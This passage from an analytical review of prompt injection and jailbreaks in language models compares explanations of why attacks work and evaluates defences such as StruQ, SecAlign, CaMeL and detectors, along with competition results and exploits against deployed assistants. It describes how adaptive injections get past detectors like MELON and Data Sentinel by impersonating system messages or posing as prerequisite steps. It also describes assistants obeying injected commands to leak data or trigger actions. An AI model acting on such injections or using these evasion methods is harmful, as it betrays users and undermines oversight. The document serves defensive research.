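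This is the strongest causal evidence for the persona account. With the same jailbreak text, changing the model's position on the axis changed whether the attack worked. The size of the effect is less certain, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using results on the same kind of jailbreak. After a 60% reduction, a model that had answered 65–89% of the prompts would still answer about 26–35% of them. Some of those replies may come from aspects of character that a single direction doesn't capture.

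It is also uncertain what the axis represents. Lu and colleagues built it from the difference between ordinary replies and role play, so it includes anything that usually separates the two, such as a sober style or a reluctance to cause harm. Capping may work by strengthening that reluctance directly, whatever character the model is playing. One could test this by capping a model while it answers harmful requests written in Base64, which involve no character. If capping stopped those answers too, the axis would look more like a general safety control than a measure of persona.

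The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and none was using step-by-step reasoning. Lu and colleagues note that none is a frontier model.

### Attacks that leave the assistant in character

All the jailbreaks in the capping experiment worked by assigning a persona, so the experiment shows that a change of persona can cause harmful compliance, but not how common this is among other attacks. Lu and colleagues did not record positions on the axis during attacks that use encoded requests, forged reasoning or forged openings, so their results don't show which of these succeed without a measurable change of persona.

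There are indirect reasons to expect that some jailbreaks work without changing the model's persona. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but other methods worked on each of their harmful requests. Forged reasoning mostly stopped working when Ye and colleagues had it reworded in plainer prose with the same argument, and it is hard to see why that would restore the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues suspect that optimised meaningless strings also leave the Assistant in place, but they did not measure this.

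Injections in tool output are, in principle, an even clearer case of an attack that doesn't require a rebellious character. Suppose Dana's email asks the garden centre's assistant to forward a price list, and the assistant does so without the user's permission. It has obeyed the wrong person while remaining polite, competent and eager to help.

Lu and colleagues did not test capping against such injections, but their other results suggest that it would do little. Practical requests with a clear end point kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis, and many injections look like such requests. Capping changes nothing when the model's position is already above the threshold. It also did not reduce the models' ability to follow instructions, which injections exploit.

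The opposite result is possible if post-training has made respect for the instruction hierarchy part of the Assistant's character. Moving a model towards the Assistant might then make it report an embedded command instead of obeying it. But the axis came from replies to questions about values and attitudes, with no tool output or conflict over authority, so it could have captured that respect only by accident. An experiment could settle this by running the same injections with and without capping and recording the model's position on the axis each time.

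### Two accounts at different levels

Defenders of either account can reply that the two are compatible. The continuation account describes how a model produces text, and the continuation may depend partly on a persona. If the hypotheses in the mixture formula are characters, each one adds its weight times its probability of complying to the model's overall probability of complying. An attack can therefore give more weight to a character who would comply, or make the character the model is already playing more likely to comply.

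Suppose the Assistant has 99% of the weight and complies 1% of the time, while a rebel has 1% of the weight and complies 90% of the time. The model then complies in about 2% of cases. A role-play prompt that raises the rebel's weight to 60% brings compliance to 54%. A misleading email that leaves the weights alone but gets the Assistant to comply 54% of the time also brings compliance to 54%. The two attacks have the same success rate, but restoring the original weights would defeat only the role-play prompt.

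Some attacks probably affect both factors. Almost any speaker would continue a forged opening, but the opening is also evidence about who is speaking. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a forged opening in Claude Opus 4's reasoning mentioned a secret goal that the model should not reveal. The model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips, then gave the user a normal, harmless answer. The paperclip goal was a natural continuation because it is a stock motive of a familiar character, the rogue AI.

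The reply about levels therefore removes the conflict in general but not in particular cases. Which factor a given attack changes is still an empirical question, and here the persona account risks becoming as hard to refute as the weak reading of the continuation account. If the Assistant forwards a price list to a stranger, one can always say that a slightly more gullible Assistant has replaced it. Nardo recognised a related problem in simulator theory, where the same probabilities can be divided into characters in many ways. Nardo wrote that without a rule for choosing one division, the theory is "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial".

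The Assistant Axis provides one such rule, because researchers can measure a model's position on it without knowing whether an attack worked. But the axis is too coarse to be the only rule. It hardly distinguishes an angel from a demon, so it could easily miss the difference between a careful assistant and a gullible one.

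## How defences and deployed systems hold up

Each explanation of prompt injection suggests a remedy, so how well a defence works is evidence about the explanation behind it. If models obey emails because nobody trained them to treat emails as data, such training should stop the attacks. If models have trouble identifying where a passage came from, marking its source more clearly should help. If attacks still succeed after both, developers will have to use ordinary software outside the model to limit what it can do. This evidence is weaker than that from a controlled experiment, because a defence can fail through poor training data as easily as through a wrong theory. A defence can also work for reasons its designers did not intend, as may have happened with steering attention heads and capping the persona.

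### Structured queries

Willison had hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data, as in a parameterised database query. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) approximates this. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately. A program called the front end joins them, marks the boundaries with reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the data that could be mistaken for a boundary marker. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because deleting one marker can join the text on either side into another.

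The front end stops only forged tags, so the model also needs training. Chen and colleagues see ordinary instruction training as a core cause of the weakness, because it teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear. They therefore started from base versions of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. They left half of the training examples unchanged and, in a quarter, added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they also put a fake boundary and a fake reply before the added instruction. In both altered groups, the correct reply answered the original instruction and ignored the added one.

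The models were tested on 208 tasks. Most of the injections were instructions to print a fixed phrase. The table shows attack success rates in percent for models with ordinary instruction training and for models with StruQ.

| Injection | Llama, ordinary | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare command | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Command to disregard earlier instructions | 12 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
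| Fake reply, then the command, with unfamiliar boundary markers | 29 | 0 | 71 | 0 |
| Fake reply, then the command, with the real markers | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Written and revised by another language model | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| Optimised using the target's gradients | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |

The ordinary models mostly ignored a bare command but almost always obeyed it when it followed a fake reply. The role confusion account would attribute this to the command now looking like a new turn from the user. But the continuation account also predicts this result, because a transcript in which one task is finished and a second has just arrived usually continues with the second task. StruQ removed the effect and barely changed the quality of the models' replies. With StruQ, Llama's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model in 67.6% of comparisons, against 67.2% without it, and Mistral's did so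 in 78.7%, against 80.0%.

The last two rows are more informative about what the models had learned. The first is for Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which a language model proposes an injection, sees whether it works and tries again. Against the StruQ models, 68% of the injections TAP produced were closely related in meaning to the original task. One kind presented the forbidden phrase as the normal signal that the task was complete. This fits the mismatched generalisation account, because training on unrelated instructions pasted into data would give a model little practice in resisting such injections. The continuation account can also explain it, because such an injection makes the phrase a plausible part of the reply the user asked for.

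### Training on the unwanted reply as well

StruQ trains a model on the right reply and lowers the probability of the wrong one only indirectly. *SecAlign* (2024) uses both. For each prompt containing an injection, it pairs a reply to the real instruction with a reply to the injected one, and trains the model to prefer the first. Nobody has to judge the replies, because the security rule already determines which one is better. The training method is direct preference optimisation, whose standard form minimises

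loss = −log σ(k × [log(P_new(wanted) / P_old(wanted)) − log(P_new(unwanted) / P_old(unwanted))])

Here P_old and P_new are the model before and during training, k is a constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69. If k is 0.1, for example, doubling the probability of the wanted reply lowers the loss only to 0.66, while making the unwanted reply a thousand times rarer lowers it to 0.41. The method therefore keeps making the unwanted reply less likely even when the wanted one has little room to become more likely.

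According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on breaking defences of this type, StruQ and SecAlign both reduced the success rate of handwritten injections to about 0%, but only SecAlign also brought the rate for optimised injections close to 0%. These results seemed to support the view that models fail for lack of the right training. But if the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues' theorem hold, training that makes a reply a thousand times rarer means that an attack must be longer to produce it, not that such an attack is impossible.

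### A mark on every token

In StruQ, only the tokens at the boundary record where a passage came from. A model reading the five-hundredth word of an email has to carry that information forward, and the words themselves may sound like a user's. Instructional segment embeddings put the information on every word. Before the first layer, the software adds a learned list of numbers for the source to the list for the token:

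input = token vector + source vector

The same word then enters the network as a different list of numbers depending on whether it appears in the system prompt or an email. A method called ASIDE gets a similar result without learning an extra vector, by rotating the vectors of all data tokens by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, this would turn (3, 1) into (−1, 3). Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions, which ASIDE rotates in pairs.

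An attacker who controls only the text cannot forge either mark, because the software applies it after the text arrives. The marks also remove the overlap at the model's input that Pant and colleagues pointed to. Wang, Jiang and colleagues' change to the position numbers worked on a similar principle.

Like ordinary tags, marking gives the model a reliable cue, but the model may not use it. Unless the training examples include commands in the data, the model can keep relying on style instead.

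An experimenter could also use source marks for a fairly clean test of whether injections succeed through role confusion or continuation. The experimenter could train two models on the same examples, one with marks and one without, and let an attacker adapt to each. If role confusion is the main problem, the marked model should resist injections that imitate a user or system message. It might still carry out an injected step that looks like a sensible part of the user's task, since identifying the step's source correctly does not make it less plausible.

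### When attackers adapt

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed list of attacks or with a general-purpose attack program. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked each of twelve defences with a method suited to it. Their automated attacks all repeatedly try candidate texts on the defended model, score the results, and use the best to produce new candidates. In one version, reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks. In another, a language model varies the most successful texts. A third uses the defended model's gradients. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

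The results for four of the defences against prompt injection are below, in percent. The StruQ figure for fixed attacks comes from the handwritten injections Chen and colleagues used.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | As low as 1 | Above 95 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1 | Above 95 |
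| StruQ | Reserved tokens and training on injected instructions | 0–2 | Success in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Preference training, improved from SecAlign | 2 | 96 |

The other defences did little better. RPO, a system prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time, and Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist them, failed 100% of the time. The adaptive search also beat four filters that try to recognise attacks before or after the model processes them. It got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. These percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

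The two remaining defences rely on a test hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no injections. Nasr and colleagues found texts that let the separate model repeat the key but still redirected the main model, which then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. These texts redefined the terms of the assigned task rather than openly replacing it.

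MELON, the other defence, runs an agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. MELON blocks any action that occurs in both runs, because such an action cannot have come from the user. A search that used no information about how MELON works found injections that beat it 76% of the time. These injections triggered the harmful action only when the user's real request was present. An attacker with full knowledge of MELON wrote this condition into the injection and succeeded 95% of the time.

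MELON relies on injections working like orders, with much the same effect whatever the user wanted. The injections that defeated it depended on the user's request, which fits the view that they work by making some continuations more plausible. One attack on prompt sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step that the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, and might even make the supposed first step more pressing. The attacks on the trained defences mostly impersonated system messages, which fits the role confusion account better. Neither group of attacks came with measurements inside the model, so these explanations are inferred from the wording of the attacks.

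### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

Let s(a) be the probability that an attack text a succeeds. A fixed benchmark with N texts measures an average:

(1/N) × [s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(a_N)]

An attacker who can try again needs only the text with the largest s(a) that a search can find. The average can be 1% while the largest value is close to 100%, and the benchmark score would not show this.

The texts on the list are also unusually easy to defend against. Researchers collected them because they worked on earlier models, so developers have had time to study them and may have trained on similar texts. In the mixture formula, training can stop a familiar kind of text from counting as evidence that the assistant will obey, while unfamiliar kinds keep their full strength. Nasr and colleagues found that defences reporting near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among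 the easiest to break. They found no measurable difference between the types of attack that beat a model with a protective prompt and those that beat it without one.

Their own tests favour the attacker in some respects. They assumed large amounts of computing power, and the search against the filters received each filter's confidence score after every try. A company can hide that score and suspend an account that sends thousands of strange emails. The success rates after adaptation therefore show that a determined searcher can find working attacks, but they do not predict how often a product will fail in ordinary use. People needed less help than the programs did. On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded in every one with only limited feedback from the target, while the search succeeded in 69%.

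Work on image recognition had shown that training against a fixed set of attacks generalises poorly, and that training against attacks optimised during training works better. Google DeepMind (2025) applied a version of the second approach to Gemini. An automated attacker generated injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios, and the developers fine-tuned the model to ignore them and complete the user's request. The developers report no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. In one email scenario, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the success rate of the TAP attack fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

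That is a large improvement, but more than half of the attacks still worked. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro behind the Model Armor filter, their search succeeded more than 90% of the time. Training helps so much that a lack of training on roles is evidently part of the problem. These experiments do not show whether enough of the right training would remove the rest. None of the twelve defences marked the source of every token or kept untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions.

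### Limits outside the model

Five of the people who worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, including Carlini and Tramèr, also helped design CaMeL, a defence of the second sort described in *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025). CaMeL is based on the assumption that a model may obey whatever it reads, so the system around the model is designed to limit the consequences.

Suppose someone at the garden centre asks the assistant to find the delivery date in Dana's latest email and put it in the calendar. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the date and create the calendar entry. A second model reads the email and returns the date, but cannot call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. One rule might allow the price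 list to be sent only to addresses the user supplied.

If the email contains a command to forward the price list, the second model may try to follow it. Nothing is forwarded, because the program has no forwarding step and the model that wrote the program never received the email. Parameterised queries separate control from data in a database in the same way.

The attacker can still corrupt the data. For example, an email can give a false delivery date, which the system will add to the calendar as if it were correct. Rules about where values may go limit the harm, but someone has to write them, and if they are too strict, the system will block legitimate work or keep asking the user for approval. The design also needs extra model calls.

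A more basic problem arises when the user asks the assistant to deal with whatever Dana wants. The right actions then depend on the email's contents, so the first model cannot plan them in advance. Letting the email's contents determine the actions would make prompt injection possible again, while preventing this would make the assistant less useful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's dilemma also remains wherever a true and a false email look identical.

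CaMeL works the same way whatever happens inside the second model, so its success is not evidence for one account of prompt injection over another. It also does little against jailbreaks in a chat window, where the harm is usually in the text of the reply and an interpreter has no action to block.

### Public competitions

Competitions test different developers' models on the same scenarios, against people who adapt their attacks. Gray Swan, a security startup, ran the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors that included the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants attacked anonymous agents with simulated tools, built on 22 models from eight companies. They could type their attacks into the chat or hide them in material the agent would read. Claude models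 resisted the attacks best. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have inflated attackers' success rate against it, presumably because they had already had weeks of practice.

A later competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2026), focused on indirect injection. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios involving tools, coding and computer use. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed at least once. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

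These rates are more useful for comparing relative strength than for estimating the danger from any one attacker. Participants vary in skill, many attempts are early failures before a success, and a team that finds a working method can reuse it. Each participant made almost 600 attempts on average. An attacker on the open internet might have fewer chances, or use a program that makes far more attempts.

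The seventeenfold difference between the best and worst models is further evidence that a developer's post-training matters a great deal, although the software around the agents could also contribute to the difference.

He and Zharmagambetov also released 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. This is only weak evidence that injections exploit quirks of individual models. Attacks that work on every model would be dangerous to publish, so the organisers presumably chose these 95 because they did not transfer.

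The competition is now held regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026. Their scenarios involve harm that is hard to undo, such as leaked private data, deleted files and unintended payments. Gray Swan has added a three-week contest with large prizes, in which people attack agents in the software that real products use. Because the rounds are repeated, attackers can adapt to new models, which isn't possible when a test reuses a list of old attacks.

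### Developers' own measurements

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

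Resistance to injections and resistance to forged openings have not improved together. Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both did slightly worse than comparable Claude models against forged openings, but Mythos 5 set a record for resisting injections, and Anthropic found Sonnet 5 especially improved over Sonnet 4.6 at resisting them. If a model had one general tendency to continue whatever it had read, training that weakened that tendency should have helped against both. The results fit better with a model that has learned how much to trust particular kinds of text in particular places. The continuation account is compatible with these results only if training explains most of them.

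The environment an agent works in also greatly affects how often prompt injection succeeds. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

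Repeated attempts clearly still pay, but less than a simple calculation would suggest. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt (1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 0.79) and would be practically certain to succeed long before the 200th. The scenarios must differ in difficulty, with some falling almost at once and others resisting for a very long time. In general, if pᵢ is the chance of success per attempt in scenario i, the share of scenarios in which n independent attempts all fail is

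average of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ≥ (1 − average of pᵢ)ⁿ

A single average success rate therefore exaggerates how much repeated attempts help an attacker in the hard scenarios and hides how quickly attacks succeed in the easy ones. Knowing which scenarios are easy and which are hard is more useful to a developer than knowing the average.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between generations. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the Fable 5 system card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in a coding test. Opus 4.8 may be weaker than Opus 4.6, but stronger attacks or different scenarios could also explain its higher rate. Only the comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is reasonably safe, because both rates come from the same test.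 Fable 5's rate was about a fifth of Opus 4.8's.

OpenAI distinguishes direct prompt injections, which are typed into the chat, from indirect ones, which arrive through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for direct injections and a higher one for indirect injections. The newer GPT-6 Sol shows the same pattern. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's 7 October figures of 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. The model therefore failed about 0.01% of the direct tests and 2.87% of the indirect ones, a rate nearly 300 times as high.

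*IH-BENCHMARK* found a similar weakness to indirect injections on average across its models, even though the hierarchy gives tool output less authority than the user. A model that had learned only to rank its sources should reject indirect injections more easily than direct ones. The weakness may arise because direct tests contain an open conflict between two people's instructions, whereas an indirect injection can look like information needed for the task. But the attackers may also have tried harder in one set of tests than in the other, so the gap between the results cannot establish this explanation.

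In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker has to find a single injection that extracts sensitive information from many unseen conversations. One version of the attack uses a model to propose injections and improves them using a probability score returned by the target system. A high success rate on this test is more serious than the same rate on a test that lets the attacker tailor the injection to one known conversation.

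The tests use such different methods that their results can't be combined into a single trend. Comparisons within one test are more trustworthy, and they show injection success falling. The rate roughly halved between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 under TAP, and fell by four fifths between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in coding. The best agents now resist the great majority of single attempts by skilled people. But these results don't show that an agent is safe against someone who can keep trying, especially when the agent operates a screen or reads material from strangers.

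### Injections in deployed products

Attacks on deployed products show how text from strangers reaches a model. Cross notes that in EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw listed as CVE-2025-32711, an indirect injection could take data out of the system without the user doing anything. Even someone who never opens the attacker's message may be at risk, because the assistant may read it while answering an unrelated question.

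Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through emails and calendar invitations. The attacker sends an invitation containing an injection. When the user later asks about the day's events, the assistant reads the invitation and follows the injected instructions. In the demonstrations, the assistant switched on a home appliance, started a Zoom video of the user, or opened a web page that revealed the user's location. After Google was told and added specific protections, the researchers reassessed the risk as very low to medium.

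The security company Tenable found two ways for attackers to get text into Gemini products through channels that few people would think of as messages. The first was the short line that a web browser sends to every site to identify itself. An attacker can write anything in that line, the site's software stores it in a log, and Gemini Cloud Assist reads it if an administrator later asks for a summary of the log. The second was a victim's search history. A malicious page could plant a query there, and Gemini's search personalisation would later read it.

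These reports show that injections can do damage through real products, but are poor evidence about why the model obeys. In the calendar attack, the assistant may have mistaken the invitation's text for the user's instruction or only treated the action as the natural next step, and the appliance would switch on in either case. Outsiders cannot see the activations or, usually, the full sequence of tokens the product assembled, and they cannot change one feature of that sequence while keeping the others fixed.

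A lower risk after Google's changes could come from a better-trained model, a filter, or a rule that the user must approve certain actions. Reports of successful attacks leave out how many attacks failed, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* showed that even a count of failures can mislead, because some models had produced no usable output. To learn about mechanism from a product, researchers would need the company's help to replay a real injection and record the model's activations. They would put the same words in the user's message, in the invitation, and in the invitation with its style changed.
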